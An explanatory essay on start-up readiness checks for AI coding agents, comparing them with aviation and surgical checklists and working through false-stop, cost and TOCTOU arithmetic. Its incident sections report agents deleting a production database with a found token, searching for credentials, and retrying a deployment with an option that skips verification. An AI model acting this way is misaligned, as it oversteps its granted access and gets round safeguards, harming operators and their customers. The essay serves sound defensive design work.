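# Readiness checks before an AI agent starts work, and why checklists fail

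## What is a readiness gate, and what is it meant to catch?

A readiness gate is a set of checks that determines whether an AI agent may start a task. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands or editing files. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) similarly defines an agent as a model operating in a loop with tools, state and a task. Agents can work for hours with nobody watching, so the last easy chance to prevent a bad run is often before it begins. Much of the evidence on whether such checks work comes from pilots and surgical teams, who used them long before software engineers used agents.

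### An overnight run

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to replace an outdated software library throughout its code. An engineer sets up the job at 11 p.m. and will read the result at 8 the next morning. The agent's continuous run, from start to stop, is one session. The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, carries out its actions and can block them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats the harness as part of what makes something an agent, because it determines what the model can reach and how far it may act. The harness is also the obvious place for a start-up check.

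Tonight's check has six conditions: the agent is on the right branch, there is no uncommitted work, the tests pass now, the build tool is present, the credentials grant only the access the task needs, and someone can restore the backup. Each is a gating criterion, a condition with evidence that settles it and a rule for what happens if it fails. For the branch, the evidence is the name that the version-control program prints, and the rule is that a mismatch ends the run.

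A repository stores a project's code and its history, usually in several branches, which are parallel versions that people work on separately. An agent that starts on the wrong branch may do a night of sound work on top of code the team has abandoned. Uncommitted work means edits that someone has made but not yet recorded in the history. If a colleague left some behind, the agent's changes mix with them in the same files. An engineer who dislikes the result and discards everything unrecorded also discards the colleague's edits, and there may be no other copy.

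If tests already fail before the agent starts, nobody can tell whether it caused a later failure. The training site JR Academy warns that new code can also hide an existing failure, which is worse, and recommends a short test run at the start of every session. The programming site Baeldung publishes a small working gate that checks the branch, uncommitted work and the build tool. The build tool, which turns source code into a working application, is the simplest case. If it isn't usable, Baeldung says, the gate ends the run in ten seconds, whereas without the gate the agent reads its instructions, makes its change and fails about forty minutes later.

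Problems with credentials and backups can do a company far more harm than a lost night of work. In April 2026 a coding agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS, a software company that serves car-rental businesses. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent ran into a credential mismatch in the staging environment, a test copy of the system. It searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database, along with every backup on the same storage volume. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that this took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and said it did not know the token could also delete production data. The latest remaining backup was three months old. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that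 the hosting provider later recovered the data, apparently in full.

A careless version of the start-up check would have passed that session. The agent had not been given the token for the task, so the check has to cover every credential the agent can reach, including any left in files. A backup did exist, so checking only for its existence would not have stopped the session either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) discusses a database incident in which one fault could destroy both the main data and the recovery data because they sat in the same reachable failure domain, and recommends keeping the recovery path outside that domain. For the overnight run, that means having a backup that the agent's credentials cannot delete and that somebody has tried restoring.

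A token like the one at PocketOS is a hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to harm if the session goes ahead. Often no harm follows, and a hazard can sit in a repository through many sessions until an agent looks for a way around an error.

### Stops, bypasses and interlocks

When a check fails, the gate can impose a hard stop or a soft stop. A hard stop prevents the agent from starting until someone fixes the fault or a named person lifts the stop. A soft stop warns the user but lets them continue. A soft stop for a slow test suite may be sensible while the engineer is still at the desk. If a scheduler starts the agent at two in the morning, the warning is only a log entry that someone may read hours later.

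A bypass occurs when an agent starts or continues work even though a required check was skipped or failed. An engineer might launch the agent by hand because the start-up script is slow, or switch off the one test that keeps failing.

Some gates may fail to stop an agent because they rely on the model to follow written instructions. In Baeldung's gate, the check is an ordinary program, but the instruction to run it and stop if it fails is in a text file for the coordinating agent. A model that misread or ignored that instruction could begin the work anyway. The same tutorial also forbids the agent to push code to the shared server, but the coding tool enforces that ban outside the model. Soldani calls an instruction in a project file a preference and a permission rule a control. Jarmak similarly says that a human reviewer's rejection is an effective gate only if it connects to an enforcement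 point that changes what can happen next. Otherwise, the run can go ahead despite the recorded rejection.

An interlock makes a dangerous action impossible while the unsafe condition lasts, which leaves no decision about whether to proceed. For example, if the company's password service doesn't issue a database credential until a test restore has succeeded, nobody has to remember the backup check, and a hurried engineer has no warning to click through. Someone can still dismantle an interlock, but that takes deliberate work.

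### Before release, before a session, before an action

A readiness gate is one of several points at which people check on agents. An earlier check came long before the overnight run, when the company had to decide whether to use the agent at all. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design for a system of several agents, includes a thirteen-question checklist for that stage. Two of the questions are whether the agent lacks write access to the controls that govern it and whether its owner can disconnect it immediately.

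At the other end, the harness can pause a single action until a person approves it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes this on a platform for scientific computing. By default, the agent edits files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking. It needs approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because changing the wrong configuration file could change its own permissions. It also needs approval each time it submits a workflow.

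These checks differ in what anyone can know when they take place. A check at release comes before anyone knows which branch the agent will find on a given night, and a check at eleven in the evening comes before anyone knows which command it will try at three. Approving each action deals with the command itself, but someone has to be awake to do it. According to Baeldung, an unattended agent that reaches an action nobody has decided on either waits for a human who is not there or runs on blanket trust. Rules written in advance, which allow some classes of action and deny others, solve part of this problem. A readiness gate solves another part, since the engineer can still fix the credentials before going home.

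Some conditions need to be checked at more than one stage. The pre-deployment checklist covers whether the system uses short-lived credentials restricted to the task, and the session check then has to establish whether the credentials for that session meet this condition. Evidence from one stage can also apply to another. An engineer who approves fifty single actions without reading them will probably not read the start screen carefully.

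### Wasted work and harm

Published preflight lists tend to mix two purposes, avoiding wasted work and avoiding harm. A missing dependency (other software that the code needs) or an expired login will eventually end the run, and finding the problem at the start wastes less work. Harm is a risk when the agent has more permission than the task needs, or when its target is something nobody can restore. Baeldung gives avoiding waste as the only reason for its gate. Agent Ops Command Center's *AI Agent Ops Preflight Checklist* covers both purposes without separating them. It lists limits on which files the agent may touch on the same page as the choice between rival coding products and a reminder to take screenshots.

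Permissions show the difference between preventing waste and preventing harm. *Gym-Anything* (2026), which is about turning ordinary software into environments for agents, includes an eleven-item audit in which every item must pass. Most items guard against waste: the application is running, the data files are not empty, and no results remain from earlier runs. The permissions item requires that the agent can write to the output directories, and the network item requires that it can connect to the outside if the task needs it. To prevent harm, a checker would have to find out where else the agent can write and what else it can reach. An agent with an administrator's password to everything would pass both items. That may be fine in a practice environment with little to damage, but a company that copied the list for its live systems would not catch an agent with too much access.

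The two kinds of fault also differ in how easily people notice them. A missing build tool produces an error every time, and the person who skipped the check loses the night's work. Excess permission produces no error. If anything, the work goes more smoothly, and on most nights nothing bad follows. An engineer who judged the six checks by experience alone would value the build-tool check and might well begin to doubt the credentials check. The harm from excess permission also tends to fall on people who had no say in starting the agent, as it did on PocketOS's customers.

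A few conditions serve both purposes. Uncommitted work usually costs an hour of untangling, and now and then it costs a colleague's only copy.

### From the cockpit to the operating theatre

Histories of start-up checklists usually begin with a crash on 30 October 1935, but the practice is probably older, since *Training in robotic surgery, replicating the airline industry* dates aviation checklists to 1920. In the 1935 crash, the Model 299, a Boeing bomber under test by the US Army, stalled just after take-off in Ohio, and two of the five men aboard died of their injuries. The investigating board found that the engines and structure were sound, but the elevator, the surface that tilts the nose up or down, was still locked (National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, *Model 299 Crash*, 1935). In some other positions, the lock would have acted as an accidental interlock by preventing take-off or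 keeping the pilot out of the seat. In its actual position, it allowed take-off but then made control impossible. Schamel's *How the Pilot's Checklist Came About* relates that the pilots who received the next twelve aircraft wrote four checklists, for take-off, flight, before landing and after landing. With those lists, careful planning and rigorous training, they flew 1.8 million miles without a serious accident.

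Surgery took up the idea in 2008, when the World Health Organization (WHO) launched its Surgical Safety Checklist; a revised version and a manual followed in 2009. *Perspectives in quality* (Weiser, Haynes and colleagues, 2010), whose authors include designers of the list and a Boeing employee, explains what they borrowed from aviation. They looked for "pause points", natural breaks at which a team can still correct an omission. They also tried to restrict the list to "killer items", steps that people often overlook and that endanger the patient when missed. The whole list was meant to take 60 to 90 seconds in most situations. They acknowledged that the analogy with aviation is weak in places. A pilot shares the fate of the passengers, and an airliner carries a second pilot whose job is to catch errors, whereas most operations have one surgeon with high authority and nobody in that second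 role.

The list has 19 items in three phases. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, a summary on the US patient-safety site PSNet, lists the phases as sign in, timeout and sign out.

| Phase | When | What the team confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before anaesthesia, with at least the anaesthetist and a nurse | Identity, site, procedure and consent; marking of the site; check of the anaesthesia machine and drugs; a working pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood; allergies; difficult airway or risk of inhaling stomach contents; risk of losing more than 500 ml of blood (7 ml/kg in children) |
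| Timeout | Before the first incision, with nurse, anaesthetist and surgeon | Everyone's name and role; patient, procedure and place of incision; antibiotics within the last 60 minutes; the surgeon's critical steps, expected duration and blood loss; the anaesthetist's concerns; sterility and equipment; essential images on display |
| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the room | The procedure actually performed; instrument, sponge and needle counts; specimen labels; equipment problems; concerns for recovery |

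Sign in and timeout correspond to a readiness gate because each comes just before a step that the team cannot simply undo. Sign out is closer to a review of finished work.

In its manual, WHO (2009) assigns the checklist to a single coordinator, often a nurse, who goes through the items aloud with the team. The coordinator "can and should" keep the team from moving on until each step is satisfactory, which makes the list a series of hard stops, at least on paper. WHO acknowledges that this may irritate colleagues. It also allows exceptions, such as going ahead without a pulse oximeter to save life or limb if the team members agree that they must. If essential images are missing, the surgeon decides whether to proceed. This is closer to a soft stop, because the person who wants to begin can also waive the requirement.

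Much of the timeout is conversation. The surgeon tells the others how much bleeding to expect, and people who have never met learn each other's names. WHO expects the checklist to be far less effective if it is only a written form. The six checks on the overnight agent include no such conversation, unless the engineer and the agent first discuss what the task involves.

A decade after the surgical safety checklist was launched, facilities in 70 percent of the world's countries reported using it, according to Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist*. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients after eight hospitals introduced it. However, *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found no significant change in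 deaths or complications after 101 hospitals adopted such checklists.

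## Which hazards can a check at the start detect, and what is it worth?

The overnight agent's credentials are fine on most nights. A check for a rare hazard therefore runs almost entirely on safe sessions, and even a low false alarm rate can cause more stops than the hazard does.

### Why most stops are false

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions and checks each for one hazard, such as a live production password in a test environment. The result depends on three quantities, with illustrative values here:

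- *p*, the base rate, is the share of all sessions in which the hazard is present (1%).
- *c*, the catch rate, is the share of hazardous sessions that the check flags (80%).
- *f*, the false-stop rate, is the share of safe sessions that the check flags (5%).

| | Check stops the session | Check lets it start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No hazard | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
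| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The check catches 80 hazards and misses 20. It also stops 495 safe sessions, so only 80 of its 575 stops are real, or about 14%. In symbols:

share of stops that are real = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Safe sessions outnumber hazardous ones by 99 to 1, so a check that stops 5% of safe sessions and 80% of hazardous ones will stop more safe sessions than hazardous ones. An engineer who investigates seven stops will typically find one real hazard.

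Catching more hazards would barely raise the share of stops that are real. Even if the check caught all 100, that share would be about 17%. Lowering the false-stop rate to 0.8% would help much more, raising the share to about half. The company could also run the check only in sessions where the hazard is common. If about 6% of those sessions have the hazard, half the stops would be real at the original error rates. A pass is still informative, because it lowers the chance of a hazard from 1% to about 0.2%.

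Suppose users override 90% of the stops, perhaps because so many earlier ones were false. If they override real and false stops at the same rate, the gate prevents 8 hazardous sessions instead of 80. The other 72 it flagged and the 20 it missed all run, so 92 of the 100 hazardous sessions go ahead, although the gate's log would still show 80 hazards caught.

The 90% override rate is an assumption. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission prompts, though many of those prompts presumably concern harmless actions. The figure of 8 also assumes that users can't tell a real stop from a false one. If they override 90% of 575 stops, they uphold about 57, and with perfect judgement all 57 would be real. The override rate alone therefore doesn't determine how much protection remains.

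### When a gate is worth its cost

To compare a gate's benefit with its cost, a company needs five more quantities:

- *u* is the share of stops that users uphold.
- *h* is the probability that a hazardous session causes harm if it goes ahead.
- *L* is the loss when it does.
- *k* is the cost of running the check once.
- *d* is the cost of the delay when users uphold a false stop.

Per session, the gate saves *pcuhL* on average. It costs *k* for the check itself and (1 − *p*)*fud* for false stops. It is worth having if the saving exceeds the cost, which rearranges to:

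*u* × [*pchL* − (1 − *p*)*fd*] > *k*

This leaves out the time and effort lost to an overridden stop. It also leaves out the work of fixing a real hazard, assuming someone would have to fix it eventually.

Suppose the check costs 50 cents to run and an upheld false stop costs 30 dollars of an engineer's time. With the rates above, if users uphold every stop, false stops cost 1.49 dollars per session on average. The gate is then worth running if *hL*, the expected loss from letting one hazardous session run, exceeds about 248 dollars. If users override 90% of stops at random, the threshold rises to about 811 dollars, because the company still pays for every check but users act on only a tenth of the stops.

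Below about 186 dollars, the expression in square brackets is negative, so upholding a stop costs more than it saves. Users who override such a gate are choosing reasonably, at least on the company's own figures.

The gate is easier to justify for a missing build tool than for an exposed production password. A test for the build tool almost never stops a safe session. With no false stops, the threshold falls to about 63 dollars if users uphold every stop, and a lost night of work easily costs more than that. For the password, suppose one hazardous session in 100 leads to a loss of 100,000 dollars. The expected loss is then 1,000 dollars, and the gate is worth its cost even if users override 90% of stops. If the chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is 100 dollars, and the gate is not worth its cost even if users uphold every stop. Few companies have enough incidents to tell those two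 probabilities apart. The expected loss is also a poor guide when a single loss could close the business.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, has a simpler version of this calculation. A reviewer checks a draft with nine financial figures, each lookup takes three minutes, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking everything takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average if the chance of such an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. The example has no false stops or overrides. A start check that also has none, and that catches every hazard, is worth running if *ph* × *L* exceeds its running cost.

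### Adding a second check

A company may add a second check to catch hazards that the first one misses. Suppose each check misses 20% of hazards. If their errors are independent, the second check misses 20% of the hazards that got past the first, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the checks share a blind spot, the second can miss exactly the same hazards as the first, and together they still miss 20%.

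Between these cases, the result depends on φ, the correlation between the two checks' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. For two checks with the same miss rate *m*:

share of hazards that both miss = *m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*)

The pair can also do better than 4% if someone designs one check specifically for cases that the other misses.

Experiments with AI models have found that their errors have correlations well above zero. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items that asked how two sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, two checks that each miss 20% of hazards would both miss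 about 10%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli also estimates how many independent votes a panel of *n* models is equivalent to, using the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ). These nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The same problem occurs in security reviews, which are closer to the work of a readiness gate. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, had eight leading models review 265 real code changes that had introduced security flaws. Individual models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. The best four each found about three in four, so if their misses had been independent, only about one flaw would have got past all four. The eight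 models together missed 23. Some flaws are probably harder for any reviewer to find, but a company relying on the reviewers to catch one another's misses would still let those flaws through.

The choice of a second check depends on what causes the blind spot. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that if one AI model writes code and another reviews it without a separate specification, both reason from the code alone. The reviewer can't compare the code with what someone intended. Two models from the same family also share training material, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

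A readiness gate can have this weakness even if it uses no AI. If a script and then an engineer read the same list of credentials issued to the overnight agent, neither would find a token in an unrelated file, like the one at PocketOS. Searching the files or asking the hosting provider which tokens are active would add different evidence.

Extra checks also cause more false stops. If two checks each wrongly stop 5% of safe sessions, independently of each other, together they wrongly stop 9.75%, or 965 sessions instead of 495. In the worst case, the checks miss the same hazards but wrongly stop different sessions. The company still catches only 80 hazards, and the share of stops that catch a real hazard falls from 14% to about 8%.

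### The check-to-use gap

Each hazard so far has been either present at the start or absent altogether, but conditions can also change while an agent works. A colleague may start editing the same files at midnight, or a scheduled job may connect the test system to live data. The check-to-use gap is the time between checking a condition and relying on it. For a check at 11 p.m., that gap can last until the next morning.

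Suppose 1% of sessions start with a hazard, and new hazards arise in 0.5% of sessions per hour over eight hours. Among 10,000 sessions, about 100 have a hazard at the start and roughly 400 develop one later. A perfect check at the start would detect about 100 of these 500 hazards, or a fifth. If *p* is the fraction of sessions that start with a hazard, *r* is the hourly rate of new hazards, and *T* is the session length in hours, this share is approximately *p* / (*p* + *rT*). It rises to half for a two-hour session and two-thirds for a one-hour session.

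A fifth somewhat understates the benefit. A hazard present at the start can cause trouble for all eight hours, while one that arises later lasts about four hours on average if nobody removes it. The perfect start check therefore removes about a third of the total time that hazards are present.

The company could repeat the check every hour, which would find most later hazards within an hour of their appearing. But repeating the check would also cause more false stops. With a 5% false-stop rate per check and independent errors, eight checks would interrupt about a third of safe sessions at least once.

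Security researchers call this problem "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench to study it in agents. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a collection that covers banking, travel, Slack and office work. They removed tasks about planted instructions and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They labelled 56 of these as vulnerable because an agent would read something in one step and later act as if it hadn't changed.

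They tried three countermeasures with the model GPT-4o:

- Prompt rewriting rephrases the user's request to discourage plans with a gap between checking and acting. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring looks for risky pairs of tool calls and halts the agent when it finds one. It detected 25% of vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference sequences, but only 14% in plans that the agent produced.
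- Tool fusing combines two calls into one operation, so that the model doesn't pause to reason between them. In the Slack tasks, it cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of actions the agent carried out) containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Across 66 tasks, that is a fall from about eight trajectories to about five, which is weak evidence that the measures remove gaps. There is much stronger evidence that they shorten the gaps, since the average gap fell by 95%, from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

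These gaps lasted only seconds, but that was long enough to matter on ordinary web pages. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten browser agents, and all ten failed on at least one kind of page change. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before it clicks. Their remedy checks the page for changes immediately before each action and cancels the action if it finds any, which leaves a gap of around a tenth of a second.

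An agent may go on using an old observation even after a warning. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, changed files just after agents had read them. The three models tested then got between 15 and 24 of 40 tasks right. Telling the agents that a file had changed raised this only to between 23 and 31. When a system refreshed the old text or made the agent read it again, all three models got all 40 right. So in an unattended session, a log message about a changed condition is a poor substitute for a new check.

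Some agents also carry notes from one session to the next, and these may be out of date before the next session starts. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that remembers which account belongs to a friend's phone number. Someone else gets the number, and the agent pays a stranger. The researchers tested agents by altering databases between sessions without telling them. Agents that trusted their notes took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, compared with 1 for agents that first checked whether the facts behind a note still held. With these checks, each success also cost about 26% less than when agents solved every task from scratch.

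Even the gate can have a check-to-use gap. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes a flaw that Anthropic has since fixed in its coding agent, Claude Code. The program asks users whether they trust a project when they open it, but in older versions, code from an untrusted project could run before they answered. A gate can prevent harm only if the harness blocks everything else until the check is complete.

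### What a start check could have done about real incidents

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which agents went beyond what users wanted, and has published descriptions of several. The table below groups them by what a check at the start could have achieved. The grouping is a matter of judgement, since most of the descriptions are only a few sentences long.

| What happened | What was already there | What a start check could have done |
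|---|---|---|
| Asked to "clean up old branches", an agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server | A vague request and permission to delete shared branches | Seen the hazard |
| After a login error, an agent searched settings and files for other credentials | Credentials within its reach | Seen the credentials, but not the later search |
| An agent attempted migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database | Access to the production database | Seen the hazard |
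| Told "cancel my job", an agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name | Permission to delete jobs, possibly including other people's | Limited the damage through narrower permissions |
| An agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster | A usable token | Limited the damage through a narrower, short-lived token |
| An agent prepared to share a script through an outside service | Access to that service | Limited the damage by blocking the service |
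| A deployment command failed a pre-check, and the agent retried with an option that skips verification | Permission to deploy | Nothing, unless the system can withhold that option |

The requests about branches and jobs are both vague, but a reader could spot the problem more easily in the one about branches, because it doesn't say which branches count as old or whether to include those on the shared server. "Cancel my job" is clear if the user has only one job. To find the ambiguity, a checker would have to look at the cluster and count the user's jobs. A credential that works only on the user's own jobs would protect other people's jobs even if nobody asked which job to cancel.

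The skipped pre-check is the hardest to prevent with a check at the start. If the task was to deploy software, the agent needed permission to do so, so a check of its permissions would have passed. The condition that later failed may still have been met at that point, because the agent's own changes could have caused the failure. An interlock in the deployment system could still have stopped the second attempt.

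Anthropic attributes such behaviour to models being "overeager", or taking more initiative than the user intended. A check at the start can find only the conditions that would make such initiative harmful, such as the agent having a password it doesn't need. Anthropic chose most of these examples to illustrate a filter that examines individual actions during a session, so they probably underrepresent the hazards that are easiest to find at the start. They also don't show how often any of these hazards occurs.

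The PocketOS case illustrates the difference between detecting a hazard and limiting its damage. The token was on disk before the session began, so a search could have found it. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting provider Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway already offered tokens restricted to a single project, but its process for creating tokens didn't make the difference obvious. If the agent had found a token restricted to an unrelated project, it could not have used that token to reach the production database. Railway's API also deleted data immediately, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

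An incident in February 2026 involved one hazard that was present at the start and another that arose during the session. The engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records what it has built in a state file, but Grigorev had recently changed computers and left that file on the old one. Without it, Terraform began to create duplicates of infrastructure that already existed.

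Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, cancelled the command and told the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to his new computer. The agent unpacked it, replaced the current state file with an older one that listed a live course platform, and then ran Terraform's "destroy" command. This deleted the platform's servers, its network and a database holding two and a half years of students' work. The automated backups disappeared too. Amazon restored the database a day later from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account.

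*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. A start check could have found that mistake by comparing Terraform's records with the running infrastructure. But the state file that pointed the "destroy" command at the live platform arrived later. A check only for the existence of a state file would have failed at the start and passed just before the deletion, when the danger was much greater.

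The weak backups were a separate hazard, also present from the start. Grigorev had assumed he could recover the data but hadn't fully tested a restore. He now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and every night an automated job creates a new database from a backup and runs a query on it. He has also turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

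### Conditions for a useful start check

A start check is useful if the hazard already exists, is observable, and will not change before the agent relies on the result, and if someone can act on a failure. The build-tool check on the overnight run meets all four conditions. The tool is either usable or not at 11 p.m., it rarely disappears overnight, and the engineer can install it before leaving.

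The backup check meets these conditions only if it includes a test restore and the agent can't delete the backup. If the restore fails late at night, the engineer may not have time to fix the problem but can still postpone the run.

A check at the start can easily detect uncommitted work, but its result may become outdated if colleagues share the same working copy. Giving the agent a separate copy removes most of that uncertainty. A credentials check is useful only if the engineer has the authority to revoke the credentials it finds. A scheduler running the check at two in the morning can't revoke a token or clarify a vague request, but it can prevent the session from starting.

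## Did surgical checklists reduce deaths and complications?

A start check can find a real hazard in time and still prevent little harm, perhaps because someone would have noticed the hazard anyway. To measure the benefit, researchers have to compare outcomes with and without the check. They have done this many times for the WHO surgical checklist. The eight-hospital and Ontario studies disagree with each other, and so do other studies.

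### Eight hospitals, before and after

In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, researchers followed 3,733 patients before hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The hospitals were in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, a town in Tanzania. All patients were at least 16, and none had heart surgery. Each hospital included one to four operating theatres in the study. After studying the first group, the researchers told a local investigator at each hospital where care was falling short, and the hospital then introduced the checklist over one week to one month.

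Major complications, such as pneumonia, wound infection or an unplanned second operation, fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, or from roughly 56 patients to 32.

The study's main weakness is that it had no control group of similar patients treated over the same months without the checklist. If care was improving for some other reason, the comparison would make that improvement look like an effect of the checklist. The researchers kept the study under a year to limit this problem. They decided against assigning the checklist to operating theatres at random because staff who learned it in one theatre would have carried its habits into the next.

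People may also work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). A data collector watched the operation for 37.5% of patients, and the results were similar whether or not one was present. This makes the Hawthorne effect a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because staff in unwatched theatres still knew that their hospital was taking part in a WHO project.

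Complications fell at all eight hospitals, but the fall was statistically significant at only three. (By the usual convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.) The biggest change was at a hospital in a lower-income country, where complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, mostly because wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist could have helped there by improving the timing of antibiotics, since the share of patients who received them at the right time rose from 30% to 96%. The overall result remained significant when the researchers left out any one hospital.

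The death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four hospitals in poorer countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four in richer countries. The smaller drop, in the richer countries, could easily be chance.

### A whole province

Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report their checklist use publicly from July 2010. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* used this policy as a natural experiment. At each of 101 hospitals, it compared three months before the checklist (109,341 operations in total) with three months after (106,370), leaving out the months around its introduction.

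Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. This study also had no control group, but that probably matters less here because surgical results tend to improve over time, which would have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

A bigger concern is that the researchers took complications from administrative data, which are less reliable than having a trained person read each chart. If the records missed the same share of complications in both periods, the comparison would still be about right. But if they included many problems that surgery hadn't caused, those could hide a real improvement. Deaths are much harder to misrecord than complications.

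Many of the patients were at low risk. About 61% had day surgery, and a fifth of all operations were on the eye. The figures show no sign that including these patients hid a large benefit for sicker ones. Deaths after emergency operations fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, about the same proportional change as for all patients.

Results for single hospitals provide very little evidence about the checklist's effect. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting it and three had significantly more, but chance alone would produce a significant change in about five of the 101 hospitals. No hospital had a significant change in deaths. The median hospital did about 650 operations in each period, with four or five deaths expected, so even a halving of deaths would have been too small to detect.

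A second Ontario study, *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario* (O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford, 2016), compared 14,458 operations on children in the year before the policy with 14,314 in a year after it. Complications followed 590 operations in each group. The odds ratio, adjusted for differences between the groups, was 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.90 to 1.14. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds were the same in both groups. For uncommon events, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two risks.

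The children's study makes a large reduction in complications unlikely, at least as measured from the records. It provides almost no evidence about deaths, because one child died in the first year and none in the second. It is not fully independent of the larger study, which covered the same province and policy and included some children.

### What the Ontario interval rules out

In the larger Ontario study, the adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 1.03. This means the effects that fit the data reasonably well range from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase.

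If nothing had changed, about 755 of the 106,370 patients in the second period would have died. The best estimate is about 70 fewer deaths, with an interval from about 150 fewer to about 20 more.

The Ontario data are compatible with no benefit and, just barely, with a 20% cut in deaths, which would be an excellent result for a list that takes a minute or two. So "no significant reduction" doesn't mean that the checklist saved nobody.

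A halving of deaths would be an odds ratio of about 0.5, far outside the Ontario study's interval. The Ontario researchers cite an earlier analysis that combined three before-and-after studies and estimated a ratio of 0.57, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.76, which doesn't overlap with Ontario's. The arithmetic supports their argument that their study was large enough to find such an effect.

WHO had estimated that using the checklist worldwide could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. With about 234 million operations a year, that would require the death rate to fall by roughly 0.2 percentage points. The best estimate from Ontario is a fall of 0.06 points, and the most favourable end of its interval is about 0.14. Poorer countries have higher death rates, so they have more deaths to prevent. The Ontario result therefore can't refute the worldwide estimate, but it gives it little support.

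The interval accounts only for chance, not for a general trend in surgery that could explain some or all of the 9% fall. The interval also describes the average effect of introducing the checklist across a province, regardless of how carefully staff used it.

### Why rare outcomes need so many operations

Suppose 10,000 patients have surgery without a checklist and 71 of them die, matching Ontario's rate of 0.71%. If another 10,000 have the same surgery under the same conditions, the number of deaths will typically differ by about 12 by chance. A checklist that cut deaths by 20% would save about 14 people. That is barely more than the chance difference, so one comparison of this size can't reliably detect the benefit.

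With 100,000 patients in each group, the same checklist would save about 140 people, while chance would typically produce a difference of only about 38 deaths between the groups. The number of people saved grows in proportion to the number of patients, but the typical difference due to chance grows only with the square root of that number.

A standard formula gives the number of patients needed. If *p*₁ is the risk without the checklist and *p*₂ the risk with it, each group needs about

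*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives the study an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if the effect is real. The table applies it to three starting risks from the studies above.

| Outcome and starting risk | To detect a halving | To detect a 20% cut | To detect a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complications, 11% (eight hospitals) | 390 per group | 2,900 | 12,100 |
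| Deaths, 1.5% (eight hospitals) | 3,100 | 23,200 | 98,000 |
| Deaths, 0.71% (Ontario) | 6,600 | 49,000 | 209,000 |

The eight-hospital study was large enough to detect a 20% cut in complications, as planned, but it could reliably detect a cut in deaths only if they fell by about half. The Ontario study included enough operations to detect a 20% cut in deaths, but only about half as many as it needed to detect a 10% cut.

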